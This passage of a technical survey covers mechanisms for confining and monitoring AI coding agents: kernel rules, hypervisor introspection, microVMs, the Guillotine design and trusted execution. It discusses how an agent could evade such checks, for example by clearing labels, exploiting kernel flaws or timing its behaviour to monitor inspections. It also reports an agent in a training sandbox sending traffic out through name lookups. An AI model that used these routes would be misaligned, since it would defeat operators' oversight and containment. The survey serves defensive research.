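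The agent must not be able to remove the rule, and ActPlane ensures this by grouping processes into domains. The policy of a domain D is everything its parent has plus whatever D adds:

policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)

If a privileged process loads the .env rule before the agent starts, the rule applies to the agent and to every program it runs. The agent can submit further rules while it works, but a checker inside the kernel accepts only changes that add to the policy or narrow what is allowed. The checker also rejects a new label that would satisfy the `unless` part of an inherited rule, because that would loosen the rule indirectly. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess to clear inherited labels when too many have accumulated. This suggestion can only apply to rules that the agent wrote for itself, because otherwise the publishing script could shed the SECRET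 label the same way. They also state that an agent cannot clear safety labels set by a higher authority.

### Other ways to keep a history

Galletta's system, BPFENCE, has a stronger formal basis but keeps simpler histories. In one case study, similar to the .env rule, it denies a network connection to any process that has read a sensitive file. The process's children inherit its history but the files it writes do not, so a second program could still send a copy of the secret. An administrator can instead keep one history for a whole container. This would block the second program, but once any process in the container had read the file, none of them could connect.

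BPFENCE derives a monitor from each rule. Galletta proves that the monitor reports a violation exactly when the rule, as formally defined, is violated, provided that the kernel delivers every relevant event. The compiler rejects rules that specify a kind of enforcement that is impossible. For example, a rule might require programs to close every file within five seconds of opening it. A program violates this rule by failing to act, so there is no operation to refuse, and BPFENCE permits only an alert. The same limit applies to instructions such as "update the documentation when behaviour changes". The kernel cannot make an agent do this, but it can refuse a later step, such as a commit, until the agent has done it.

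BPFENCE handled all seven case studies correctly, but each involved only one attack program and one harmless program. Its threat model also assumes an attacker who is not trying to evade the rules. The results are encouraging for agents that make mistakes, but they provide little evidence of how well BPFENCE would work against an agent that tries to defeat it.

In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a kernel monitor can follow information through a file to an unrelated program. Agent-Warden records such links without blocking anything. In the test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file, another process renamed it, and a program that the agent had not started read it later. A log kept by the agent's own software ended before the last step. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each of its two versions, on two types of processor. It increased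 running time by 0.2% to 3.5%.

This was a prepared scenario that used only ordinary file operations. Agent-Warden misses data that programs exchange through memory-mapped files or through io_uring, a Linux interface that lets programs queue requests in shared memory. It can also lose a file's label when the kernel runs short of memory and discards its working record of the file, so an agent that waits long enough might get past it. Recording tools in general have such weaknesses. Houssel and colleagues reviewed 13 and concluded that most cannot guarantee that their records are complete and unaltered.

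### How well ActPlane's rules worked

Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with other checks on 190 traces, which are recorded stretches of coding work. For each of 38 rules from their study, they had an agent generate two compliant traces and three violations. In one violation the agent broke the rule directly through a tool call, in another it used a script, and in the third it hid the forbidden step behind a harmless-looking command. They ran each check on every trace, and a language model judged the outcome.

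| Check | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant traces left alone (of 76) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the three checks on tool calls detected 34% to 40%. The tool-call checks did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the hidden ones. This is good evidence for moving checks of this kind into the kernel.

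The gap between the two versions of ActPlane has a different cause. The version without explanations detected 75.4% of violations, nearly as many as the version with them, but the scoring also required the agent to learn of the violation and try to comply. Agents did so in only 31.4% of detected cases after a bare refusal, against 97.7% when they received a reason. The explanations also account for much of the difference on compliant traces, probably because the judge counted every unnecessary warning as an error and the version without explanations gives no warnings. Explanations clearly help an agent that makes honest mistakes, but an agent that works against the check could use them to find out which rule to get around.

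Many of the remaining errors came from translating the rules. A language model translated all 607 enforceable rules into ActPlane's language for less than three cents each, and every translation compiled after at most one retry. However, a rule that compiles can still have the wrong meaning. In the trace experiment, 17 of the 18 mistaken interventions came from rules that matched too broadly. Detection rose to 94.7% when the model revised its rules using the violations they had missed, but this figure is optimistic because the test used the same traces that had prompted the revisions. The semantic gap remains, but it now lies between the written instruction and the translated rule, where a person can review it before the agent starts.

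A separate test used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that involve something unsafe, such as sending out passwords or wiping system settings. Without ActPlane, the agent did the unsafe thing in 106 tasks; with it, the kernel ended the operation in 78 of those, or 74%. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks where the agent had acted safely without it. The misses included harmful chat messages, harmful file contents and changes made inside another service, where the kernel hooks could not detect the effect. The model that wrote the rules had read the task descriptions, which themselves led to the unsafe action. The test therefore shows that a kernel can enforce a prohibition somebody has thought of in advance, but not how ActPlane would handle a planted instruction that nobody expected.

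### Cost per call and cost per task

A kernel check can be slow compared with the operation it checks. Galletta measured 1.318 microseconds (millionths of a second) for opening and closing a file, and a BPFENCE rule with one clause added 0.240 microseconds, or 18.2%. About 70% of the added time was spent working out the file's path. In ActPlane, the median time to open a file rose from 0.58 microseconds to 1.24 with one rule, 6.92 with 32 rules and 13.40 with 100 rules, a 23-fold increase.

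Over a whole task, the relative cost is

n × c / T

where n is the number of checked calls, c is the time added to each, and T is the length of the task. Suppose an agent works for 60 seconds and opens 10,000 files in that time. BPFENCE would add 10,000 × 240 nanoseconds, or 2.4 milliseconds, which is 0.004% of the task. ActPlane with 32 rules would add 63 milliseconds, about 0.1%. The percentages are so small because an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. Zheng and colleagues put a single model turn at 2 to 10 seconds.

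Measured overhead is higher than this estimate because programs make other checked calls besides opening files, and starting a program adds more overhead. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% overhead to a replay of 68 tool actions and 6.5% to compiling the Linux kernel, which involves constant file access and many short-lived processes. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. BPFENCE reduced a busy web server's request throughput by 5.5%. No rule fired in any of these tests, so the figures exclude the overhead of handling violations. Even so, kernel checks are fast enough for most coding agents.

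### A language model in the kernel

In the systems above, whoever writes the rules makes any judgement about meaning, and the kernel only applies the rules. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) moves this judgement into the kernel. The design runs on Anima OS, Son's experimental operating system, rather than Linux. Agents run in a sandbox and reach tools through functions that the kernel provides. Fixed rules first check the format of each tool call, the agent's trust level and the rate of calls, and look for known attack phrases. A language model with about seven billion parameters then judges whether the action is dangerous.

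The kernel does not wait for the model to write an answer. It compares the scores that the model gives to two possible next words:

s = logit(Dangerous) − logit(Safe) − correction

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A logit is the model's raw score for a word, and the correction removes any general bias towards either word. The result, p, is a confidence between 0 and 1. If p is above 0.90, which corresponds to s of about 2.2, the kernel refuses the call. If p is between 0.70 and 0.90, the kernel allows the call and logs a warning.

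Son tested the system on 101 tool calls that he had written and labelled himself. It caught 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and wrongly blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.789. Without the model, the fixed rules caught only 10 dangerous calls, and F1 fell to 0.357. The model therefore greatly improved detection on this test, but the test is small and has no independent labels.

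A judgement took 358 milliseconds when the model ran as ordinary software on the same machine. Inside Anima OS, on a different set of prompts, a judgement averaged about 2.6 seconds. All agents share one copy of the model and take turns, so even at the faster speed the kernel can judge fewer than three calls per second for the whole machine. If the model fails, the kernel denies every tool call, which is the safe choice but stops every agent at once.

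In return for this delay, code in the agent's sandbox cannot alter the check or call a tool without it. But running in the kernel gives the judge no extra information. It still evaluates one tool call at a time, so a request to run the project's publishing script would look as harmless here as in the harness.

The trusted computing base also grows considerably, because it now includes the model's parameters and the software that runs them. Son's kernel loads the model from a disk file without checking a signature, so anyone who can replace the file can change every decision. Even without the model, the kernel has about 194,000 lines of code, far too many to verify by Anderson's standard. Son calls the gateway verifiable because calls pass through a single point, but this only helps to show that a check takes place, not that its result is correct. The gateway also does not yet cover six system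 calls that reach stored data, the network or other agents.

The model can run in a separate process while a small component in the kernel enforces its decisions. This provides most of the benefit of running the model in the kernel. AgentKernel already divides the work this way for its lists of permitted files and addresses.

### One kernel for every container

Operators often run agents in containers, which are groups of ordinary processes. The kernel restricts which files, other processes and network connections each group can reach. All containers on a host share its kernel. If a process in one container exploits a flaw to take control of the kernel, it can clear labels, unload eBPF programs, falsify logs and bypass the isolation between containers. ActPlane, BPFENCE and Agent-Warden exclude a compromised kernel from their threat models.

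Dirty Pipe, one such flaw, let an unprivileged process overwrite protected files, and Galletta notes that attackers could exploit it through system calls that default container settings allow. Two flaws from 2026, Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) and Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), affect different parts of the kernel, but in both exploits a process sets up an unusual kind of cryptographic connection to the kernel and then runs a program that has elevated rights. One BPFENCE rule against this sequence can cover both flaws while an administrator waits for a patch. Such rules only work against patterns that somebody has already identified, and they have to stop the exploit before it gains control.

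A seccomp filter can help in a different way, by refusing system calls that the agent never needs so that it can't reach flaws in the code behind them. The benefit is limited for a coding agent, which needs a wide range of calls to compile and run arbitrary programs. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code, and even the part that any one machine uses is much too large to meet Anderson's third condition.

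The risk from kernel flaws depends on why the agent might act dangerously. An agent is unlikely to exploit a flaw by accident, so a kernel check is very robust against mistakes. An attacker who misleads an agent can give it a finished exploit to run. An agent that works against the check may be able to write its own exploit, so researchers have begun testing whether AI agents can break out of containers. An operator can run each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so that a flaw in that kernel no longer directly exposes the other agents. An agent that compromised its own kernel could still disable a check inside it.

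## Checks in a hypervisor

A check in the hypervisor can keep working even if an agent takes over its virtual machine's kernel, because the hypervisor still controls the memory, processor and devices that the kernel uses. But it has even less information to work with than a check in the kernel, because the hypervisor handles memory pages and device requests rather than files and programs, which exist only inside the virtual machine.

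### How a hypervisor keeps control

The operating system and programs inside a virtual machine are its guest software. When the publishing script reads the database password from memory, it uses an address v that has a meaning only within its own process. The guest kernel keeps tables, G, that translate v into what the kernel treats as a physical address. The hypervisor keeps a second set of tables, H, that translates the result into a location in the machine's real memory:

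real location = H(G(v))

An agent that has taken over the guest kernel can rewrite G but not H, because H has no entries for the memory that holds it. H also has no entries for the memory of the hypervisor or of other virtual machines. If the guest uses an address that H doesn't cover, the processor stops the guest and gives control to the hypervisor.

Most instructions only calculate or move data within the guest's own memory, and the processor runs these directly at full speed. When the guest tries to run a restricted instruction, the hypervisor either carries out a safe equivalent or blocks it.

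Virtual disks and network cards work through shared memory. The guest kernel sends the report by putting packets in an agreed region and signalling its virtual network card. The hypervisor or its helper program collects the packets and can inspect, delay or drop any of them.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003), in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, argued that a hypervisor would be much harder to attack successfully than an operating system. Two research hypervisors of the time had only about 30,000 lines of code each. A hypervisor needs no file system. It only has to keep guests apart, while an operating system must also let programs share files and devices safely. They expected the remaining flaws to be mostly in device drivers, whose programmers are often less careful about malicious input.

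Many current systems depend on more code than this. Virtual machines on Linux commonly use KVM, which is built into the host's Linux kernel, so the whole host kernel is part of the trusted computing base. The guest can directly reach only a small part of that kernel, but a flaw there could expose the host.

### From containers to full virtual machines

Sandboxes for agents differ in how much of the host the agent's programs can reach. Containers share the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source sandbox, puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the agent's programs and the host's kernel, and runs it as an ordinary program. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry intercepts the programs' system calls and carries them out itself, and it can make only a restricted set of system calls to the host. The Sentry can use the processor's virtualization features to separate itself from those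 programs, but gVisor's *Platform Guide* notes that the sandbox has no virtual hardware and remains a process on the host.

A microVM has virtual hardware and its own complete kernel. AWS, which developed the microVM software Firecracker, lists Firecracker's devices as a virtual network card, a virtual disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. A full virtual machine imitates an ordinary computer, including its firmware and many kinds of device.

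| Sandbox | Kernel that handles the agent's system calls | Parts of the host within direct reach |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | The host kernel's system calls |
| gVisor | The Sentry, an ordinary program | The Sentry, which can use a restricted set of host system calls |
| Firecracker microVM | The guest's own | A few simple virtual devices |
| Full virtual machine | The guest's own | Virtual firmware and many virtual devices |

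Firecracker starts in under 125 milliseconds on one of AWS's server types. Its memory overhead is about 3 MB per virtual machine, compared with 131 MB for QEMU, a widely used program for running full virtual machines, according to Justin Lin's notes on the 2020 Firecracker paper. *What Is a Firecracker microVM?*, a page from the cloud provider Fly.io, says a conventional virtual machine takes several seconds to start and has hundreds of megabytes of overhead. The measurements are some years old, but Firecracker should still save time and memory because it emulates fewer devices. gVisor has no fixed allocation and takes memory and processor time from the host as needed, according to gVisor's *Resource Model*.

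These savings matter less for coding agents than for very small programs. If an agent's virtual machine has 2 GB of memory, QEMU's 131 MB adds about 6%. A 125-millisecond start-up is also short compared with a model turn, which takes seconds. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for a lighter sandbox, argues that containers and microVMs are too heavy for a single Python command that takes 50 milliseconds, and that gVisor slows or breaks some build tools. The first objection applies mainly when the harness starts a new sandbox for every command. An operator can avoid most of this overhead by using one microVM for the whole job.

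Agent platforms have largely chosen microVMs. *Tide* (2026), a study of their memory use, names Amazon's AgentCore and the sandbox provider E2B among the platforms that give each agent its own microVM. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for macOS, treats containers as weaker than microVMs. It leaves open how microVMs compare with Seatbelt, a macOS mechanism that enforces a detailed policy in a shared kernel, and the answer depends on which attacks the operator expects. Not everyone thinks microVMs are enough. *Airlock* (2026), another sandbox design, cites an August 2026 post by the security company Trail of Bits titled "VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents".

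### Confinement and judgement

A virtual machine confines an agent without checking whether its actions are acceptable. In an ordinary microVM, the publishing script can still send out a report that contains the password, because the hypervisor simply forwards the packets. On the platforms that *Tide* describes, the harness also runs inside the microVM. An agent that took over the guest could therefore disable both the harness's checks and the kernel's, and the hypervisor would still forward its packets.

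An operator can add oversight at the points where data leaves the virtual machine. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that does this. Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM without a network card. The guest can communicate with the host only through a virtual socket, and a program on the host handles everything that passes through it. This program requests a decision from a separate signing service before a command starts from the host, a connection opens or a changed file goes back into the project. The service records each decision in a form that lets outsiders check later whether the record has been changed.

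Web requests go through a proxy on the host. If the requested site is on an allowlist, the proxy looks up its address, refuses the request if the address belongs to an internal network, and otherwise queries the signing service. Other sites also need a person's approval, and the connection waits up to two minutes for it. The proxy looks up their addresses only after approval, because the lookup itself can carry data. According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot by hiding traffic in name lookups, which the network filter did not cover.

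Tracekit Box handles the .env rule by never copying .env into the virtual machine. If the script needs an access key for the web service, it receives a meaningless placeholder. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key in one specified header of requests to that service, so the virtual machine never holds the key.

The database password does not fit this scheme, because a database login is not usually a web request. The simplest solution would be to run a temporary database inside the virtual machine with a password that works nowhere else. That password could still leak through the report, but it would be useless to anyone who saw it. If the tests need the real database, the operator must put the real password inside the virtual machine and rely on other checks to keep it there.

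Ghosh states two limits on the system's guarantees. It does not record the programs that a command starts inside the virtual machine, and it does not judge what the agent sends to an allowed site. He accepts the first limit because an agent that controls the virtual machine could kill or deceive monitoring software inside it, whereas harm outside the virtual machine must pass through the host. This reasoning is good for data theft and damage to other systems. It is weaker for bad work inside the project, such as a sabotaged test, which would come back as an ordinary file change for someone to review.

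The host program also becomes a target. Testing with malformed inputs revealed nine faults, all since fixed. The most serious could have sent a real key to the wrong site while recording the permitted one. Tracekit Box has about 25,600 lines of code, in addition to Firecracker and the host kernel. It passed all 13 end-to-end checks, but these were scripted, and nobody has yet tested it with a capable agent that was trying to escape. Ghosh also hasn't measured how much it slows an agent down.

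### Reconstructing guest activity from memory

A hypervisor can also examine what happens inside a guest, which Garfinkel and Rosenblum named virtual machine introspection. The hypervisor can read all of the guest's memory, but only as raw bytes, so an introspection tool has to reconstruct files, processes and connections from them.

To list the running programs on Linux, for example, a tool has to find the guest kernel's process records. Each record contains a process number, a name and the address of the next record. The tool gets the address of the first record and the position of each field from debugging information for that exact kernel version. It translates the address through G, reads the record, and follows the link to the next one until it has the whole list. If a kernel update moves the name field by eight bytes, a tool that still uses the old position reads the wrong data.

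Garfinkel and Rosenblum built a prototype called Livewire to test the idea. They modified a commercial hypervisor, adapted an existing program for analysing kernel crashes, and wrote six checks, which included the following:

- A "lie detector" asked the guest for its list of programs and compared the answer with the list in kernel memory. A difference meant that something in the guest was hiding programs.
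- A memory scanner searched for text that appears in known attack tools. It often found a tool before anyone had run it, sometimes while the guest was still downloading it over an encrypted connection, because the decrypted data was already in memory.
- A memory guard used the hypervisor's page tables to make the kernel's code and its table of system calls read-only. If anything tried to change them, the hypervisor stopped the virtual machine.

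In tests against publicly available attack tools, Livewire's memory guard prevented all the kernel backdoors from installing themselves, and its lie detector worked well against tools that hid processes. The memory scanner initially raised false alarms, because a search term such as "adore", the name of one backdoor, also occurs in ordinary text. Checks that waited for a forbidden event caused no measurable slowdown as long as none occurred. These results show that introspection can work, but the attackers had not designed these tools to evade it.

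Introspection can also fail safely. If Livewire crashes, the hypervisor can keep the virtual machine paused until someone restarts the check. A check inside the guest's kernel is harder to make fail-safe, because a serious fault may crash the kernel too or leave it unprotected.

### Why introspection is fragile

An introspection tool runs outside the guest, but it relies on the guest kernel to lay out the guest's memory as expected. An attacker who controls that kernel can change the layout. Garfinkel and Rosenblum describe a known trick in which the attacker makes a second system call table and changes the kernel to use it. The tool continues to examine the original table, which is intact but no longer in use. Livewire locks the memory that this trick has to change, but Garfinkel and Rosenblum acknowledge that many other important structures remain unprotected.

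An attacker can also target the tool. If the last record in a list points back to the first, a tool that doesn't check for loops will follow the links forever. The attacker could also use malformed data to exploit a programming error and take control of the tool. Livewire therefore runs the part that interprets guest memory as a separate process with few privileges.

Later researchers tried to make introspection tools easier to build. *Space Traveling across VM* (Fu and Lin, 2012) describes writing these tools by hand as tedious and error-prone, and presents a system that automates the work by redirecting a kernel's reads of its own data to the monitored guest's memory. This removes much of the programming, but an attacker who rearranges the guest's data could presumably still mislead the tool.

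Jain, Baig and colleagues reviewed research on introspection in *SoK* (2014). They conclude that it has produced powerful tools, but that much of the progress came from trusting the guest operating system again. This considerably weakens the case for introspection, because its main purpose was to give reliable results after an attacker had taken over the guest, and many of the tools are reliable only if the guest kernel remains uncompromised.

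Researchers also disagree about how well introspection can stay hidden. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) lists as an advantage that it is hard to detect from inside the guest. Garfinkel and Rosenblum thought it almost impossible to hide a hypervisor, because some operations take longer in a virtual machine than on real hardware, and they warned that timing could also reveal the introspection tool. These views are partly compatible, because most agents in the cloud run in virtual machines anyway, so an agent that detects a hypervisor learns little about whether anyone is inspecting its memory. But a tool that pauses the guest for each inspection may leave noticeable gaps in time, and an agent that learned the schedule could behave well when an inspection was due.

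Some processors can also encrypt a guest's memory to protect it from the cloud provider. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hypervisor then can't read the guest's memory, so ordinary introspection stops working.

### The .env rule seen from the hypervisor

In principle, introspection could enforce the .env rule with labels, as ActPlane does in the kernel. The hypervisor would pause the guest whenever a program opened a file, and an introspection tool would read the guest kernel's memory to find the file's name and the process opening it.

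Monitoring system calls from the hypervisor would duplicate the kernel's own work, more slowly and less reliably. Garfinkel and Rosenblum warned that monitoring every call this way could add significant overhead. The monitoring tool would also need updating for every new kernel version, while a check at a Linux Security Modules (LSM) hook receives the file and process directly.

Watching the virtual disk would be simpler. The hypervisor handles every disk read, and a tool that understands the file system could recognise the blocks that hold .env. But the guest kernel keeps recently used files in memory, so later reads may never reach the disk. A disk read also doesn't show which program asked for the file.

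Searching memory looks more promising, since the hypervisor can read the report before the script encrypts it, though a search would still miss a disguised password. The tool could pause the guest whenever it was about to send data and search for the password. But the script needs the password for its tests, so finding it in the script's memory wouldn't show that the script was sending it. The tool would have to determine which part of the memory was about to be sent.

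A better use of the hypervisor is to protect a check in the guest's kernel. ActPlane could track the data while the hypervisor kept ActPlane's code and the kernel's read-only, as Livewire's memory guard does for the kernel. This would stop an attacker from overwriting the check but would not protect the labels, because ActPlane has to change them constantly and the hypervisor cannot easily distinguish a proper change from a malicious one. An agent with control of the kernel could leave ActPlane's code untouched and clear the SECRET label.

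gVisor offers another way to combine information with protection. The Sentry handles files and processes itself, so a check there could work from roughly the same information as one in the Linux kernel. An agent that took over the Sentry would disable the check, but would still need a way through the restricted set of host system calls before it could control the host.

### Direct access to a GPU

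Firecracker doesn't support accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in a large AI model. This seldom matters for a coding agent, because its harness usually calls a model that runs on other machines. It is a problem when the agent's task is to train a model, or when an operator wants to confine the software that runs the model.

A hypervisor can provide a GPU the same way it provides a network card, by receiving each request from the guest and passing it on. This mediation reduces speed. In the 2020 comparison that Lin summarises, Firecracker's virtual network card carried about 15 gigabits per second, compared with 44 on the host. Mediating GPU work could be harder still, because a model may send the GPU a very large number of small requests.

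Operators who need speed therefore often assign the real GPU to the guest. The hypervisor adds the GPU's control registers to H, and the guest's driver then sends commands directly to the GPU. Some devices support SR-IOV, a standard that lets one device appear as several, so that each guest can have its own. A separate hardware unit limits which parts of main memory the GPU can read or write, so that the guest can't use the GPU to get around H.

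Assigning a GPU directly to a guest can preserve isolation, but the hypervisor no longer receives the guest's individual commands to the GPU, so it cannot log or refuse them. It still controls which guest has the GPU and can take it away. A tool that reads only the guest's main memory will also miss anything held in the GPU's own memory.

### Guillotine

In *GUILLOTINE*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a computer on which a model could never directly access a device. They want to contain a model that could cause catastrophic harm and that studies its surroundings for a way to escape, which is a more demanding threat model than those behind most sandboxes. Machines that share hardware can leak information to each other even when software isolation holds, so Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate processor cores and memory.

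No wires connect the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, so the hypervisor no longer needs second-level page tables to protect that memory. The hypervisor's cores have private connections to the model's cores and memory, and can pause a model core, read or change its contents, let it run one instruction at a time, or turn it off. They can also prevent the model's cores from creating new machine code after start-up, which is meant to stop a model from rewriting the software it runs on.

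All contact with devices goes through ports. A port is a permission to use one particular device, and it works like this:

1. A model core writes its request into a region of memory that it shares with the hypervisor.
2. It then signals a hypervisor core. The hardware limits how often it may do so, to prevent a flood of signals from blocking the hypervisor.
3. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the device itself.
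4. It puts the result in the shared memory and signals the model core.

The same procedure applies to GPUs as to disks and network cards. Mickens and colleagues forbid SR-IOV and similar techniques because the hypervisor must be able to monitor each exchange as it happens. In principle, this ban solves the problem of direct assignment, since every command would again pass through the hypervisor's check.

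This system requires new chips because ordinary processors lack the separate memory and private connections it needs. Mickens and colleagues argue that the new chips would be simpler in some respects because they could omit several features that support normal virtualization. But a chip maker would still have to design and produce them, and operators would have to pay for cores that run only the hypervisor. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run, and they ask governments to require it for dangerous ones.

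The harder problem is deciding which requests are acceptable. Guillotine leaves this largely to a misbehaviour detector, which the paper treats as a black box. When the detector raises an alarm, the machine can move to stricter isolation levels, the last of which involve physical kill switches. Mickens and colleagues suggest several kinds of detector. Some would examine the model's internal calculations, while others would filter only its inputs and outputs. They say the best choice depends on the model.

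The Guillotine paper also calls for a formal proof that the hypervisor's code is correct, which is realistic for a small program. However, it counts the detector as part of the trusted computing base too. If the detector is a language model, the base fails Anderson's third condition no matter how carefully the rest is verified. Guillotine would give a detector excellent access to the model and a reliable way to stop it, but would do little to help a poor detector interpret what it found.

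In the running example, the information available to the hypervisor depends on where the agent's tools run. If the model runs on Guillotine and the publishing script runs on an ordinary machine, the hypervisor receives only the tool call that names the script, which is no more than a check in the harness would receive. If the script also runs on Guillotine, the hypervisor handles its disk reads and network traffic and can inspect its memory, so the difficulties of introspection apply again. The ban on new machine code would also stop the agent from compiling a program and running it on Guillotine. The agent could still run a script through an interpreter that was present from the start, because the processor treats the script's text as data.

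The paper does not measure how much delay mediating GPU work would add, and the amount could vary widely. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that a model takes 20 milliseconds to produce each word and that the hypervisor adds 5 microseconds to each GPU request. If each word takes 1,000 requests, the hypervisor adds 5 milliseconds, or 25%. If the model's software can combine the work for a word into a single request, the added time falls to 0.025%. Neither figure includes the time that the detector needs. The hypervisor would also have to either approve each combined request as a whole or examine every step in it, and examining every step would bring back much of the delay.

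## Trusted execution and attestation

Checks in the kernel and the hypervisor are reliable only if the people who run the host machine are honest and still control it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes most of this dependence because the host's kernel and hypervisor can't read or alter the TEE's encrypted memory. Attestation lets a remote party verify which code started inside the TEE.

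A TEE helps oversight when the operator runs the monitor inside it, because an agent that takes over the host still can't reach the monitor. If the operator runs the agent inside a TEE, the same isolation protects the agent from any monitor on the host.

### From launch to signed report

The current TEEs for server processors are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both protect an entire virtual machine, including its kernel. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes the threat model for AMD's version, in which the cloud provider might run a malicious hypervisor, restore old memory contents, attach malicious devices or start the virtual machine from an altered image. The virtual machine's owner relies on the provider only to keep it running. The host can therefore stop a TEE at any time but can't read what is inside.

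On AMD's processors, a launch works like this:

1. The hypervisor asks AMD's firmware, which runs on a separate security processor, to begin a launch.
2. It hands over the virtual machine's initial contents one memory page at a time, and the firmware adds each page to a running hash.
3. The hypervisor ends the launch. If the owner has supplied a signed statement of the expected hash, the firmware compares the two and refuses to start the virtual machine if they differ.
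4. Software inside the running virtual machine requests a report and supplies 64 bytes of its own choosing. The request passes through the hypervisor, but under a key that only the virtual machine and the firmware share.
5. The firmware puts the hash, the 64 bytes, its own version numbers and the machine's settings into a report, and signs it.
6. The owner checks the report and sends passwords or other secrets only if satisfied.

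A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find different data with the same one. In slightly simplified form, the firmware computes

LD ← Hash(LD ‖ page ‖ metadata)

where LD is the launch digest, ‖ joins pieces of data together, and the metadata includes the type of page. Each step takes in the previous result, so changing one byte on the first page changes the final digest.

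The firmware derives its signing key from the version numbers of the firmware and microcode and a secret unique to the chip. An update therefore produces a new key, and old firmware can't sign as if it were the new version. AMD issues a certificate for each key.

Intel divides the work differently. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, hardware instructions produce the report, then the Quoting Enclave, a small protected program on the same host, confirms that the report came from that host and signs it. An enclave is a TEE that holds a single program or a small system image.

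### Signature, measurement and freshness

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks for whoever receives a report.

The verifier checks the signature by following a chain of certificates up to one that the chip maker published. This shows that a genuine processor signed the report. Intel also recommends checking that the TDX components are recent enough, since a genuine processor may run firmware with known flaws. Intel's lists of current versions and withdrawn certificates expire after 30 days, so the verifier has to keep fetching new ones.

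Next, the verifier compares the measurement, a hash of the code, with an expected value that someone must have computed from software they know. If the verifier can't build the same image from published source code, a matching hash shows only that the software is the same as last time.

To check that a report is fresh, the verifier sends a random number, called a nonce, which the virtual machine includes in the report field reserved for its own data. An old report lacks the new nonce, so the verifier can detect a replay. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes a product that fills this field with a hash covering the nonce. The field can also hold the hash of a public key that the virtual machine has just generated. The owner can then encrypt a password with that key so that only this virtual machine can decrypt it.

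### The chip maker, its firmware and the building

A TEE replaces trust in the host with trust in the manufacturer. For TDX, Intel lists the processor, the TDX module, certain signed code modules and the Quoting Enclave as trusted. The host's operating system, hypervisor, start-up firmware and administrators are untrusted. AMD lists the security processor's boot loader and operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the processor's microcode as trusted.

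Attestation depends on the security of the manufacturer's keys as much as on its chips. Anyone who obtained AMD's or Intel's certificate-signing keys could certify a fake processor and sign whatever measurements they liked. Intel's customers must register each server with an Intel service when it first starts, and again after swapping a processor. In one of the two registration methods, the service stores the server's keys in a form Intel can decrypt. AMD also offers a signing key that comes from its key service instead of the chip's secret, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. Bicakci warns that state-level attackers with inside knowledge of a processor may be able to forge reports, and that side channels such as cache timing and power use can still leak data.

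The reliability of attestation also depends on who has physical custody of the machine. Researchers have published attacks by people with physical access to a server, and Intel and AMD say their products are not meant to protect against such attacks. A company that wants to prove something about a machine in its own building is therefore in a weaker position than a cloud provider's customer, because it has both a motive to cheat and physical access.

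The owner must also trust everything inside the TEE. With TDX or SEV-SNP this usually includes a complete Linux kernel, so the trusted software above the hardware is no smaller than before. A hash identifies this code but doesn't make it small enough to verify, as Anderson's third condition requires.

### Graphics processors and the cost of encryption

NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode extends the protected area to a GPU. The GPU starts in a confidential state and produces its own attestation report, and the hardware and driver encrypt traffic between it and the main processor and other GPUs. NVIDIA has offered this mode on its Hopper and Blackwell chips, and describes the version in its newer Rubin platform as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. Attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system is a new difficulty at that scale, according to the description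 of a talk at CC Summit (2026).

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100, and the loss shrank as inputs and batches grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200.

The most detailed figures are for the newer B200. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models running on the same machine with confidential mode on and off.

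| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Language model on one GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
| Language model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Language model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Unpatched software, or long prompts with short answers | 30–40% |

In confidential mode, calculations run at full speed, but communication is slower. Sending one command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds, compared with 3.45 normally. In a synthetic test, a step with about 181 separate commands took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When the software recorded the whole step and submitted it as a single command, the step took only 4% longer. The gain resembles the one in the invented figures for Guillotine, although this test didn't include any inspection of the commands.

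Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor in this field, tested one machine, and didn't measure the time for attestation or start-up. But the academic H100 figures are also low, so performance overhead is probably not the main obstacle to running models in a TEE. Faster connections between processors and GPUs may reduce it further, and *EnclaveX* names two, Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-IO, which NVIDIA's GPUs did not yet support.

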